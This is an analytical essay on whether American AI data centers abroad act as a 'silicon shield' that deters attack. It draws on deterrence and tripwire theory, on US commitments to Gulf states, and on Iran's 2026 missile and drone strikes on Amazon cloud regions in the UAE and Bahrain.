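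The formula leaves out the destroyed equipment, and that loss might not fall on Americans. Epoch AI thinks the chips will probably belong to G42, an Emirati AI company, with OpenAI as the user. If an attack destroyed the whole gigawatt, G42 and its backers could lose up to $37.9 billion in buildings and hardware, and OpenAI would lose the use of them. Ownership could change, because Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42 will become mostly American-owned, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). This would give American investors a larger stake in the site's survival, but the Emiratis would give up some control.

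### How much foreign compute is under American control

American companies operate many data centers abroad, including some that governments promote as a way to depend less on other countries. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, collected public information on 775 existing and planned data center projects in 123 countries outside the United States. They recorded who ran each site or provided its cloud services, and used investment as a rough stand-in for computing capacity.

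American companies operated 18 percent of the projects, but these accounted for 48 percent of the $360 billion in total investment. The American share of investment was 56 percent among projects described as having AI uses. Host-country operators accounted for 11 percent of total investment and Chinese operators for 5 percent, most of it inside China.

The estimate of the American share may be too low, because the researchers could not identify an operator for 36 percent of the investment. American companies had about three quarters of the rest. On the other hand, Chinese projects are poorly documented, and the researchers began by searching each country for "sovereign compute projects", which may have favored projects that governments advertise. The data also end in the third quarter of 2024, before the large Gulf agreements of 2025.

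Richardson and colleagues go on to estimate that American law could reach about 76 percent of the world's compute. They start with the 54 percent of capacity located in the United States and add 48 percent of the remainder:

0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 = 0.76

This measures legal reach, not dependence. Washington may be able to order an American operator in Jakarta to hand over records or cut off a customer, even if hardly anyone in America would notice the site's loss. A data center that serves local shops and ministries earns money for its American operator but may do little else for the United States. A host can therefore give up a lot of control over its compute without giving Washington much reason to protect it.

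### What the adversary would lose

The same four factors apply to an adversary that uses the host's compute. For Iran, C was close to zero, and so was the loss. No amount of American investment in the Gulf would have changed that.

China has more at stake in Southeast Asia. Chinese companies rent AI chips in data centers there. Epoch AI explains that American export controls generally allow this, subject to sanctions checks and limits on how customers use the chips. How much they rent is unclear. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks who owns chips rather than who uses them, and it suggests that most Chinese-owned chips are in China.

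Losing a rented site would matter more to China than losing an equally large one would to the United States. By the end of 2025, China had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents, or about 10 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022. A site as large as the UAE's first phase would have equaled about an eighth of that, but less than 2 percent of the compute in the United States. Export controls would also make the site harder for Chinese companies to replace.

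China also has an interest in the region because restricted chips are smuggled through it. Seer and Tseng's *Courting the "compute neutrals"* describes Malaysia as a critical point on the smuggling routes. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total. An attack on Malaysia could close the route, but China would keep the chips it had already received. A smuggling route therefore raises S, the adversary's own loss, less than a rented data center does.

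China's stake in rented chips may also disappear before it can deter China from attacking the data centers that house them. If a war with the United States looked likely, the US government could tell American operators to cut off their Chinese customers, and China could move important work home. Dependence on chip factories is harder to end quickly. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States, because chips go into so many of the things it makes.

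Few hosts have even the beginnings of a mutual stake. Richardson and colleagues found both American and Chinese operators in only five countries: Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia. The UAE could gain a mutual stake through its data centers' customers. In July 2026 the US Commerce Department lifted restrictions on chip exports to the country, and Just Security notes that this also removed limits on China's remote use of data centers there. Such use would give Beijing, but not Iran, a reason to want the sites intact, though people who worry about China's access to American chips see it as a danger.

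### What the host would lose

The work that matters most to the host country may use very little of a data center's capacity. A bank's payment system, which people need to buy food, uses far fewer chips than an AI model. Putting both on one site exposes the bank to attacks aimed at the AI or at the American company that runs it.

The formula badly understates this loss if V is the rental price. At $12 billion per gigawatt, a megawatt rents for $12 million a year. Suppose one megawatt runs the payment systems of a country with an annual output of $500 billion, and an outage stops 1 percent of economic activity for a day. The cost is about $14 million, more than a year's rent, and it rises with each further day. Rerouting abroad may be technically easy but illegal for a bank if the law requires its records to stay in the country. The Amazon sites in the UAE and Bahrain were still offline in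 July 2026, four months after the first strikes, a long outage for any customer without a copy elsewhere.

The host can also lose future data centers. Just Security estimates that if the war delays construction by six months, raises building costs by 10 percent and requires modest insurance premiums, a UAE data center will probably earn less than an American one. Foreign engineers can also leave. Only about 15 percent of the UAE's AI specialists were educated there, compared with over half in Saudi Arabia and over 90 percent in Israel. An American company can respond by building its next site in Texas, but the UAE would lose that investment.

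### Why backups cut both ways

The United States would lose less in an attack on a host's data centers if it had backup capacity elsewhere, so it would have less reason to defend them. Without backup, it would have more reason to defend them, but an adversary that wants to hurt the United States would also have more to gain by destroying them.

The inequality shows how these effects compare. Suppose that each billion dollars of American loss is worth b to the adversary and raises q, the chance of an American response, by k. If the adversary has no stake of its own in the site, hosting makes an attack more attractive when

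p × b × L > R × k × L

L cancels from both sides, leaving p × b > R × k. Making the site harder to replace increases the larger of the two effects, and having a backup reduces it, but neither determines whether hosting is dangerous or protective.

This assumes that the patron's willingness to respond grows steadily with its loss, which is probably wrong for small losses. A loss of a few billion dollars may have no effect on a decision to fight, but an adversary can gain from even a small outage if the public notices it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that p is 0.5, R is 80 and b is 1, and that q rises by 0.01 for each billion dollars of loss above the first ten. At a loss of $6 billion, the middle estimate for the UAE gigawatt, the adversary's expected gain rises by 3 and its expected cost doesn't rise. At $40 billion, the gain rises by 20 and the cost by 24. With these numbers, hosting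 protects the country only when the American loss is above about $27 billion. Below that level, hosting leaves the country more exposed, and building a somewhat larger site could increase the exposure before further growth reduced it.

A host cannot easily stay above such a level, because other countries keep building. Epoch AI estimates that new AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months. At that rate, a site that does not grow will soon be a small part of the total. Companies also change their plans. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI had intended to expand its site in Abilene, Texas, to 2.1 gigawatts but then sent the extra capacity elsewhere. Companies also want backups for ordinary commercial reasons, and a host that tried to forbid backups would probably lose the investment.

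The host has more control over its own banks and public services. Keeping working copies of their systems abroad, and changing any laws that forbid this, would give an adversary less to gain from frightening the population. It would hardly affect the American response, because the US interest in the site does not depend on local services such as payment apps.

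## Whether an economic stake becomes a promise to defend

An attack on a host country's data centers could cost the United States billions of dollars and still leave it free not to respond. A loss gives a government a reason to respond, but a commitment goes further by making it damaging or impossible to stay out. An adversary that sees an economic stake but no commitment can still hope that Washington will decide the fight isn't worth it.

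### Sunk costs and tied hands

The political scientist James Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways leaders can convince others that they are serious. They can sink costs by spending money in advance, for example to mobilize troops. Or they can tie their own hands by arranging to suffer later if they back down, usually by making a public promise that voters will punish them for breaking.

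The difference matters once an attack has happened. In another simplification, the patron responds when

G + A > W

where

- G is what the patron would gain by responding,
- A is the penalty it would suffer for standing aside,
- W is what responding would cost it.

Suppose the patron has already spent 30 on the host, and would gain 10 but lose 25 by responding. Responding leaves it at −45 and standing aside leaves it at −30, so it stands aside. The 30 doesn't affect the choice because the money is gone either way. If the patron had also made a promise and would lose 20 by breaking it, standing aside would leave it at −50, and it would respond.

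Sunk costs can still deter. If a government spends heavily on an ally, an adversary may conclude that the government cares about that ally, since an indifferent one would have kept the money. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff, whether they sink costs or tie their hands. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. Fearon admitted that real leaders do not always behave as the model predicts.

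A privately owned data center is a poor signal that the United States will defend the host country. Companies build data centers to make money, whatever the president intends to do in a war, so an adversary learns little about Washington's intentions from the construction. In the Gulf, the host often supplies the capital and may own the chips, so much of the sunk cost isn't American. The data center also doesn't commit the president to respond to an attack, because ignoring the damage would break no promise.

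A destroyed building also adds little to G. When Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990, the United States could get the oil fields back by fighting, but fighting cannot restore a burned-out server hall. Responding can only protect other sites and discourage the next attack.

### What happens when someone trips the wire

Fearon's distinction builds on the work of Thomas Schelling, an economist who applied game theory to the Cold War. Reiter (2025), in the *Introduction* to his book *Untied Hands*, describes several methods of tying hands that Schelling identified, including alliance treaties and deliberately running the risk of an accidental war. Of these methods, the tripwire most resembles hosting a data center. A tripwire is a force too small to stop an invasion, but its soldiers' deaths would draw their government into the fighting. Schelling's example was West Berlin, where 7,000 American soldiers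 could not have held off the Red Army. He wrote that they could die "in a manner that guarantees that the action cannot stop there".

In *The Truth About Tripwires*, Reiter and Poast (2021) doubt that the deaths of a few soldiers guarantee a military response. The United States pulled its peacekeepers out of Beirut and Mogadishu after losing troops there in 1983 and 1993. President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation after attacks on two American destroyers killed 126 people in October 1941. Even an attacker who expects a response may hope to win before it arrives.

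Their best evidence comes from Korea. In March 1949 North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung, asked Stalin to support an invasion of the South. Stalin asked how many American troops were there. Kim said up to 20,000, and Stalin declined. By September the North Koreans estimated the number at 500 to 2,400. Stalin approved the invasion the following April, on the understanding that it would be over before the Americans could do much about it.

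Reiter and Poast conclude that the larger force deterred an attack and the tripwire did not. The comparison is useful because the same two leaders faced the same question a year apart, but other things had changed, including the first Soviet nuclear test and the Communist victory in China. When the North attacked in 1950, the United States did intervene, which is the response a tripwire is meant to threaten. Reiter and Poast also argue that a large British force in Belgium could have deterred Germany in 1914, but that claim is harder to test because Britain never sent one.

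Berlin itself is weaker evidence than Schelling thought. Soviet and East German archives contain no sign of a plan to invade West Berlin, so the garrison may have had nothing to deter. *Tripwire Force Deployments* (2025), a later chapter of Reiter's book, adds that the United States took steps to make troop deaths less likely during the Berlin crises of 1958–59 and 1961 because it wanted to decide for itself whether to go to war.

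The political scientists Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward tested the theory on American public opinion and described their first experiment in Good Authority's *How do we know if U.S. troops in South Korea ...* (2018). They recruited 1,200 people online, showed them five pairs of invented conflicts that varied randomly in 15 features, and measured how each feature changed support for American intervention.

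| Feature of the conflict | Compared with | Change in support for intervention |
|---|---|---|
| A few thousand US troops in the victim country | No US troops | About +3 points |
| Tens of thousands of US troops | No US troops | About +3 points |
| An alliance treaty with the victim | No treaty | About +5 points |
| Roughly even odds of success | Almost certain success | About −6 points |
| Success unlikely | Almost certain success | About −15 points |
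| More than 10,000 US casualties expected | Several hundred | About −17 points |

These scenarios did not include a direct attack on American troops, which is what is supposed to trigger escalation under tripwire theory. Musgrave and Ward tested such attacks in two further experiments in *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021). The attacks raised support for escalation only modestly, and respondents seemed to want revenge more than they wanted to protect America's reputation. Musgrave and Ward concluded in *The tripwire effect* (2023) that the effect is at best far weaker than many analysts and officials assume.

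Surveys about hypothetical wars may not capture the anger that follows real deaths. A president can also shape that anger. Reiter and Poast cite research by Rachel Stein, who found that a vengeful public rarely forces a reluctant leader into war but gives support to one who wants it.

Some research supports the tripwire argument. *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (2018), a University of Chicago dissertation, argues that even a small force makes it harder for a government to stay out of a war, because nationalism makes the loss of those troops hard to accept. Using data since the Second World War, Gartzke and Kagotani's *Being There* (2017) found that American forces on an ally's territory strengthen deterrence, while forces stationed nearby are associated with more deterrence failures. That finding supports keeping troops in a host country, but it doesn't show how much of the deterrence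 comes from the risk of their deaths and how much from their ability to fight.

Allies seem to value a force's ability to fight. In *Rethinking Reassurance*, Blankenship and Lin-Greenberg (2018) argue that a token force shows resolve but hardly changes the military balance, and that allies may fear it will be withdrawn in a crisis. They later surveyed defense experts in the Baltic states and Central Europe, who were most reassured by permanent bases and large ground deployments, according to Mastro's summary in *Reassurance and Deterrence in Asia*. Mastro, an Asian security specialist, doubts that the results apply outside Europe and argues that a force acts as a tripwire because it is in danger, not because of its size. The surveys also measured how safe allies feel, and an ally can feel safe even if its enemy is not deterred.

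### Data centers as tripwires

None of these studies asked about data centers, so applying them takes judgment. The most obvious difference is that an attack on a data center would kill few Americans. Even a very large site needs only a few hundred staff once it is running, many of them local or from third countries, and a company can send the Americans home when tension rises. If revenge drives the small tripwire effect the experiments found, an attack that destroys equipment but kills nobody should produce a smaller effect. Under Mastro's definition, though, a handful of American engineers at a likely target would matter more than their number suggests.

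A patron can reduce its exposure before fighting starts by withdrawing a data center's staff and moving much of its work elsewhere. This weakens the data center's apparent advantage over troops, which is that the building can't leave in a crisis. Reiter's account of the Berlin crises suggests that governments take such steps when they can.

A data center also lacks the ability to fight, which Reiter and Poast consider most important. Twenty thousand troops lower p, the chance that an attack succeeds, but servers lower it only if someone brings air defenses to protect them.

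Data centers have political backers that a garrison lacks. An attack on one could frighten investors and lead some of the world's richest companies to ask the White House for help. That might raise A, the penalty for standing aside, even if no one died. But the companies would not necessarily ask for retaliation, since an operator with several other sites within missile range might prefer a quick ceasefire.

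All this suggests that data centers raise q, the chance of an American response, only a little. Support in a survey is not the same as the probability of war, but the three-point effect that Musgrave and Ward found for troops looks small next to the nine points by which q had to rise to deter an attack on Host B in the earlier example.

### Whether compute will bind Washington as oil did

The case for a stronger effect rests on history. In their CSIS essay, published shortly before the war, Yacoubian and Zabin predict that compute will bind Washington to the Gulf. They point out that oil and compute both require huge upfront investments, which keep companies and governments working together for years. Both are also dual-use, meaning that civilian economies and armed forces depend on them. They expect an unequal interdependence, in which Washington relies on the Gulf to expand AI quickly and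 the Gulf relies on Washington for the technology. The 2025 US National Security Strategy described the Middle East as less important than before, and they think the growth of compute there will prove it wrong.

In *Trump-MBS summit*, Gause (2025), a specialist in Gulf politics, similarly compares AI companies to the American oil companies that built the Saudi oil industry in the 1930s and 1940s. The oil companies helped keep the two countries close for decades, and he thinks AI companies could too if the planned data centers are built. He would consider real economic interdependence a surer sign of American commitment than an executive order.

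But oil's own record is mixed, because America's stake in it made a promise to defend the Gulf more likely without guaranteeing one. In January 1980, President Carter declared that the United States would use force if necessary to stop an outside power from taking control of the Gulf. Americans had been pumping Saudi oil for four decades by then, but it took the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan to prompt the declaration.

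The 2019 drone and missile attack on Saudi oil plants stopped about 5 percent of the world's oil supply. The United States imposed sanctions and sent air defense units to the kingdom, but it did not strike back. Gause, who attributes the attack to Iran, writes that Washington did nothing in response, which is a little too strong. If losing that much oil did not bring military retaliation, losing a single data center is unlikely to. Even the first full gigawatt in Abu Dhabi would be a smaller share of the world's AI compute than the lost oil was of world supply, and its work would be easier to move than an oil field.

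Oil and compute also differ in how they tie a patron to a place. A buyer who wanted Gulf oil had to deal with whoever controlled the territory, whereas companies can choose where to put compute. They are building most new data center capacity in the United States, although Yacoubian and Zabin call the Gulf states "increasingly indispensable" to the expansion of AI.

### What Washington has promised the Gulf

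Steven Cook went further than the oil comparison when he told Semafor that "AI is the mother of all insurance policies". But the documents the United States has signed with Gulf governments are much less clear than an insurance policy, which states who pays and for what, and the ones that mention defense have little to do with AI.

The firmest promise is an executive order that President Trump signed on September 29, 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Assuring the Security of the State of Qatar* (2025). It commits the United States to treat any armed attack on Qatar's territory, sovereignty or critical infrastructure as a threat to American peace and security. After such an attack, the United States "shall take all lawful and appropriate measures", including military ones if necessary. It must also keep joint contingency plans with Qatar. The order doesn't define critical infrastructure,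 but the phrase could easily cover a large data center.

Trump's executive order on Qatar is a promise to defend, but the president decides which measures are appropriate, and the order gives nobody a right to enforce it. CSIS's *Why Trump's Executive Order on Qatar Marks a Historic Shift* points out that the guarantee is unprecedented for an Arab country, but that the next president can easily reverse it. Reiter and Poast note that the United States also deliberately wrote loopholes into its alliance treaties after 1945, including the freedom to decide how much help to send. But withdrawing from a treaty is slower and more public than revoking an order.

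The executive order guaranteeing Qatar's defense came three weeks after Israel's strike on Hamas leaders in Doha on September 9, 2025. *Trump signs an executive order vowing to defend Qatar*, an Associated Press report published by PBS, described the order as an effort to reassure the Qataris after that attack. Semafor instead links the guarantee to an Iranian strike on Doha in June, the month Iran fired missiles at an American air base in Qatar. The order cites Qatar's hosting of American forces and its work as a mediator, but does not mention AI. Investment may have won goodwill in private, but the public record gives no reason to credit data centers for the guarantee.

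Saudi Arabia got less. Trump and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman signed a Strategic Defense Agreement in November 2025 but have not published the text, so it may contain more than they have disclosed. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), the agreement makes it easier for American defense firms to operate in the kingdom, secures Saudi money to offset American costs and affirms that the kingdom sees the United States as its main strategic partner. None of these terms obliges either country to defend the other. Gause considers the lack of a clear public commitment a setback for Riyadh. Two months before the agreement, the Saudis had signed a mutual defense pact with Pakistan, as CFR's *U.S.-Saudi Ties Deepen* notes, which suggests they were not relying on Washington alone.

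The two governments signed an AI memorandum on the same day as the defense agreement, but this does not show that the agreement was a reward for AI investment, because the defense talks are older. The Biden administration was negotiating a treaty before October 2023, and its secretary of state called a pact "potentially very close to completion" in April 2024, according to Breaking Defense's *F-35, tank sales part of new US-Saudi strategic defense agreement* (2025). Saudi Arabia did not launch Humain, its state AI company, until May 2025. The crown prince also promised to invest nearly $1 trillion in the United States, which may have helped secure the deal. But the argument for protection requires American property to be at risk in Saudi Arabia, and Saudi investment in the United States does not put it there.

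Pax Silica, the State Department's coalition for AI supply chains, is a product of the AI boom. The United States and six other countries signed its founding declaration in December 2025, and 25 countries had signed by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Pax Silica Timeline* (2026). The declaration covers minerals, energy, chips, manufacturing and AI infrastructure, and promises economic cooperation rather than defense. In November 2026, ten members, including Qatar and the UAE, signed the San Francisco Declaration, which aims to stop the unauthorized transfer or misuse of technology, as Combs (2026) reported in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*. It also sets up five working groups on protecting strategic technology and critical infrastructure, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). These groups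 can help a host protect its chips from theft, but they do not commit anyone to defend it against a missile attack.

The agreements behind individual data centers mainly give Washington control. Kody McKinley, a US Army veteran, calls data centers "the new military bases" in War on the Rocks' *Silicon Statecraft* (2025). His main example is Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42, which came with an American board seat and pushed the Emirati company to cut ties with China's Huawei. McKinley values such deals because American officials can audit the host's use of the technology and cut off access. He concedes that the deals "are not treaties". A host that accepts these terms gives the United States influence over its behavior without receiving a promise of defense.

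### Proposals for a declared policy

Washington could make the missing promise by adopting the policy Emily Harding urged in her CSIS essay, which would treat an attack on critical American companies' assets as an attack on the United States. She would leave the list of companies vague, so that the threat covers many of them without forcing the government to act for each. She wants Washington to respond to the first test of the policy with "decisive force". She also wants intelligence agencies to share more with the companies, and suggests that the government act as a backup insurer if private insurance excludes war.

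Security experts have called for something similar without specifying the details. At a workshop for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), 14 people from industry, government and civil society scored possible improvements to AI security. They ranked a national AI deterrence strategy first in importance, meaning clear government policies to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets. The strategy was not among the ten most cost-effective proposals, a ranking that also considered how hard each would be and how much others were already doing. The group was small and considered AI systems in general, not missile strikes on American property abroad.

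As of early December 2026, no government is known to have adopted Harding's policy or an equivalent. The Qatar order comes closest, but it protects Qatar's infrastructure, whoever owns it, and does not cover American companies in other countries.

Harding's vagueness makes the threat less credible. Schelling thought that a threat is most believable when it leaves "as little room as possible for judgment or discretion". A president who has never said which companies count can decide after an attack that this one doesn't, and an adversary will know that. If G42 owns the chips in Abu Dhabi and OpenAI only uses them, it is also unclear whether an attack would hit an American company's assets. Naming the companies would make the threat more credible, but it would also show an adversary which others it could attack at less risk.

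A promise of protection may also encourage companies to build in dangerous places. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Gulf site saves a company $200 million a year compared with Texas but has a 2 percent yearly chance of a $20 billion loss. That risk costs $400 million a year on average, so the company builds in Texas. If the government covers three quarters of war losses for free, the company's share of the risk falls to $100 million a year and it builds in the Gulf, leaving taxpayers with the other $300 million. Charging the company a premium that reflects the risk would solve the insurance problem, but charging for the risk to the soldiers who would carry out the military threat is much harder.

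Harding could reply that some of this risk-taking is worthwhile. She warns that without government help, technology companies may become less willing to support the armed forces and businesses that depend on them. This argument is stronger for a site that American forces use than for one a company chose for its cheap electricity.

Hosts might also take more risks. A government that expects American protection could spend less on its own air defenses or provoke a neighbor it would otherwise have appeased, and so drag the United States into a war. According to *Dangerous allies* (2025), some of the most authoritative research finds that allies do this extremely rarely, while other researchers think their colleagues have dismissed the danger too soon. Reiter thinks it is rare because governments fear ending up in the wrong war and so avoid binding themselves. If he is right, Washington will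 probably leave itself a way out of any promise it makes about data centers, and an adversary will have some reason to think Washington might take it.

Even a firm policy of this kind would protect companies rather than the countries that host them. An adversary that took it seriously could leave the American data centers alone and attack the host's refineries, ports or desalination plants instead. The rest of the country would be no safer unless Washington extended its promise to cover it.

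## The attacks on Gulf data centers in 2026

In 2026 Iran attacked American data centers in the Gulf, along with ports, gas plants and a luxury hotel. After the United States and Israel began bombing Iran on February 28, Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces, including the UAE and Bahrain. In the first days it fired 165 ballistic missiles and more than 540 drones at the UAE alone, according to 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*.

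### Three Amazon sites in eighteen hours

The first three hits on Amazon were spread over most of a day, according to the company's notices. At about 4:30 p.m. local time on Sunday, March 1, unidentified "objects" struck a data center in the UAE and started a fire, and the fire department shut off the power. At 8:56 the next morning, Bahrain time, Amazon began investigating errors at a site in Bahrain, according to the copy of its notices in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). Three minutes later it reported new connection problems in the UAE, where a second site had lost power, according to another copy in IsDown's *Increased Error Rates* (2026). It was still the evening of March 1 at Amazon's headquarters in Seattle, which probably explains why news reports usually date all three hits to that day.

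Amazon first described the problem as a "localized power issue". Early on March 3, Gulf time, it confirmed that drones had directly struck two of its facilities in the UAE and that a nearby drone strike had damaged one in Bahrain. The strikes caused structural damage and power loss, and putting out the fires caused water damage.

The second hit in the UAE disrupted far more than the first. Amazon divides each cloud region into availability zones, which are data centers or groups of them with separate power, so that a fire in one zone doesn't stop the others. The UAE region has three. Amazon designed its main storage service to survive the loss of one zone, and the service ran normally for the rest of March 1. When a second zone failed, storage errors rose sharply and customers could no longer start new virtual machines anywhere in the region. The control panel they needed to move their work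 elsewhere also malfunctioned. An attacker who understood the design would have aimed at two zones, but Iran may have hit both by chance.

### Threats, a ceasefire and the July missiles

By March 24, the software company Elastic was warning its customers of a further disruption in Bahrain (*Connectivity disruption for AWS Bahrain (me-south-1)*, 2026).

Both Iran and the US-Israeli campaign targeted data centers. After the first Amazon strikes, the US-Israeli campaign hit a Tehran data center belonging to Iran's state-owned Bank Sepah. Iran issued a list of 29 technology targets. In March the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, named Google, Microsoft, Palantir, IBM, Nvidia and Oracle, according to Shopifreaks' *Iran hits two Amazon data centers in Bahrain with cruise missiles* (2026).

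Iran also claimed to have hit an Oracle data center in Dubai, but the claim remains disputed. Neither government's account is enough to settle it. The IRGC has an interest in exaggerating, and DW reports that the investigative group Bellingcat found evidence that Emirati authorities repeatedly played down the effects of Iranian drone strikes.

In early April the IRGC threatened American technology companies across the Middle East, including Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Apple. A day later a strike hit an Amazon facility in Bahrain, according to a Financial Times report cited in Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reports that a second AWS zone in Bahrain failed that month, which took the whole AWS Bahrain region offline.

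In April, Iran's armed forces also released a video threatening Stargate UAE, the site OpenAI plans to use in Abu Dhabi, if the United States bombed Iranian power plants. The video showed a map captioned "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). American troops use the base, and Iran had attacked it during the war. Iran also threatened G42, the Emirati company behind the project, according to the Gulf research institute AGSI.

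A ceasefire followed, but in July President Trump declared it over. On July 21, after ten nights of American strikes, the IRGC announced that cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's "central data infrastructure" in Bahrain, according to CNBC's *Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* (2026). BTW Media's *IRGC claims cruise missiles destroyed AWS Bahrain infrastructure* reports that none of Amazon, Bahrain or the United States confirmed this, and that Amazon's status page showed no new impact. According to Shopifreaks, Bloomberg found damage at two Amazon sites in satellite images, but the images don't show how severe it was. The missiles therefore probably hit something, but they didn't interrupt a working service, because Amazon's Bahrain region had been offline since April.

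No later strike on a Gulf data center is known as of early December 2026.

### From a few hours to permanent loss

The March strikes interrupted banking and payments in the Gulf, and Amazon badly underestimated how long repairs would take.

| Date of Amazon's notice | What Amazon expected |
|---|---|
| March 2, morning (UAE) | Recovery "multiple hours away" |
| March 2, evening (UAE and Bahrain) | At least a day |
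| March 3 (UAE and Bahrain) | A prolonged recovery, with no date |
| April 30 (UAE and Bahrain) | Several months |
| September 15 (UAE) | No recovery of data held only in one zone; more news "in the coming months" |
| September 15 (Bahrain) | No recovery of data held only in the region; more news in early 2027 |

The Bahrain outage lasted longer than some outage trackers show. Pingoru lists it as resolved on April 21, after 50 days. But the database company MongoDB, citing Amazon's April 30 update, told customers in *Impaired Cluster Operations* that their workloads in Bahrain were not running and that they could neither move them nor restore them from backups held there.

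The UAE region also got worse after March. In its September notice, which StatusGator reproduces, Amazon lists the zone that had kept running through the first strikes as affected. It gives no reason for the change.

It is unclear whether the July missiles turned a long outage in Bahrain into a permanent loss. Amazon still expected to recover in April but had given up on the data by September. However, it also gave up on the data in one UAE zone with no known July strike, so the spring damage alone could have caused the permanent loss in Bahrain.

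Amazon says most customers had restored backups or worked around the missing data and moved to other regions before it declared the losses permanent. In the earlier formula for the patron's loss, u, the share of work that nobody can easily reroute, was therefore probably small. But T, the time needed to replace the capacity, was already more than six months and in Bahrain will be at least nearly a year. The formula also omits the loss of data, which a company cannot recover by renting chips in another region if it kept no other copy.

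The attacks hit general cloud regions, and no AI developer is known to have lost a large training run. The attacks are therefore weak evidence of how the US government would react to the loss of a frontier training cluster.

### What Iran said it wanted, and what it probably wanted

Iran's main stated reason for the attacks was that the American military used the data centers. Responsible Statecraft largely accepts this, arguing that Washington made investment in the sites a test of Gulf loyalty and then put them to military use. Alhurra's *Iran War Poses New Challenges to the Gulf's Burgeoning AI Industry* reports that Iran also cited American government support for the AI sector, a justification broad enough to cover almost any AI company in the region. Iran gave another reason in July. According to *IRGC Attacks Amazon Data Center in Bahrain in Response to US Strikes* (2026), from the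 Russian state outlet Sputnik, the IRGC called the attack on Amazon a response to American strikes on Darkhovin, a nuclear power plant under construction.

Iran may have believed that American forces used the sites, but the servers had been off for three months by the July attack, so military use doesn't explain that attack well. Iran might have wanted to prevent repairs, but it seems at least as likely that it wanted to announce publicly that it had hit a famous American company.

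Iran probably attacked the data centers partly to cause economic pain. Just Security describes Iran's attacks on the Gulf monarchies as an attempt to push the United States toward a ceasefire. Frozen payment apps would add to that pressure, but only a little compared with the damage to energy exports. Iran's closure of the Strait of Hormuz cut the combined export capacity of four Gulf oil producers by about 6.7 million barrels a day, according to CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*. Strikes on Ras Laffan, Qatar's gas complex, halted production of liquefied natural gas and sent European gas prices to a four-year high. If economic pressure did win Iran a pause in the fighting, most of that pressure probably came from the disruption to oil and gas.

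Soliman thinks Iran also wanted to frighten investors and make company boards ask whether the Gulf was stable enough to invest in. The published threats fit this aim well, because naming Nvidia or Google takes no effort and may worry their shareholders even if no drone attack follows.

The April video's third purpose was to deter the United States from bombing Iran's power plants, as Trump had been threatening to do, by threatening Stargate UAE. By late May there had been no widespread exchange of attacks on power plants, but this doesn't show that the threat to Stargate worked. Soliman considered it almost certain that Iran would retaliate against Gulf energy plants if its own were bombed, and the threat to those plants gave Iran much more leverage than a threat to an unfinished data center. Stargate UAE had no working capacity in April, and by July only a first batch of chips had reached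 G42. Since most of a data center's cost is computing equipment, a strike in April would have put only a fairly small part of the planned investment at risk.

Iran's response to the reported Darkhovin strike is harder to interpret. Iran attacked Amazon's disabled buildings, even though it had a reason to carry out its threat against Stargate if it regarded Darkhovin as a power plant. It may have considered a strike on an unfinished reactor a lesser provocation. It may also have wanted to keep the threat against Stargate, the more valuable target, as leverage, or doubted that its missiles would get through the defenses around Abu Dhabi.

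### What Washington did

No separate US response to the attacks on Amazon's data centers is publicly known, but one would have been hard to see because the United States was already bombing Iran when the first drone hit. In July, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said its ten nights of strikes were meant to weaken Iran's ability to attack commercial shipping. Those strikes also came before the July attack on Amazon, so they can't have been a response to it.

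There is no public sign that Washington sent air defenses specifically to protect the data centers. National defenses stopped about 95 percent of Iran's drones up to early May, but Soliman notes that they were not designed with giant AI sites as a main concern. In May he was still urging the Gulf states to make defense arrangements, possibly with the United States, that would give compute the same priority as energy facilities. This suggests that no such arrangements existed yet.

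Washington's clearest help to a host country was a Commerce Department rule published on July 14, as the fighting was resuming. The rule lifted restrictions on exports of advanced chips to the UAE and put the country in the same favored category as longstanding NATO allies. G42 can now buy chips without the security conditions that the department attached to earlier shipments. In Just Security's view, the administration wanted to get AI investment moving again and to reward a vocal supporter in the war, and the financial ties between Trump's family and G42's royal owner may have contributed to the decision.

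The rule can be read as support for the idea that compute ties Washington to the Gulf, since the administration responded to the attacks by deepening the relationship. But the rule doesn't oblige the United States to defend the UAE, and no new American promise to do so is known. Just Security finds that the UAE made no new security commitments to the United States either. The rule also allows many more valuable chips within range of Iranian missiles, which would give Iran more leverage from threatening Stargate than it had in April. The rule did nothing for Bahrain, which had lost its entire Amazon cloud region.

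Iran attacked the Ras Laffan gas complex in Qatar even though Qatar has the firmest American security guarantee of any Gulf state. The 2025 executive order behind that guarantee explicitly covers critical infrastructure. The United States was already at war with Iran, so it is impossible to tell whether the order changed the American response to the attack.

### Whether the silicon shield failed

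Hosting American data centers did not deter Iran from attacking the UAE and Bahrain, or from hitting Amazon's data centers there.

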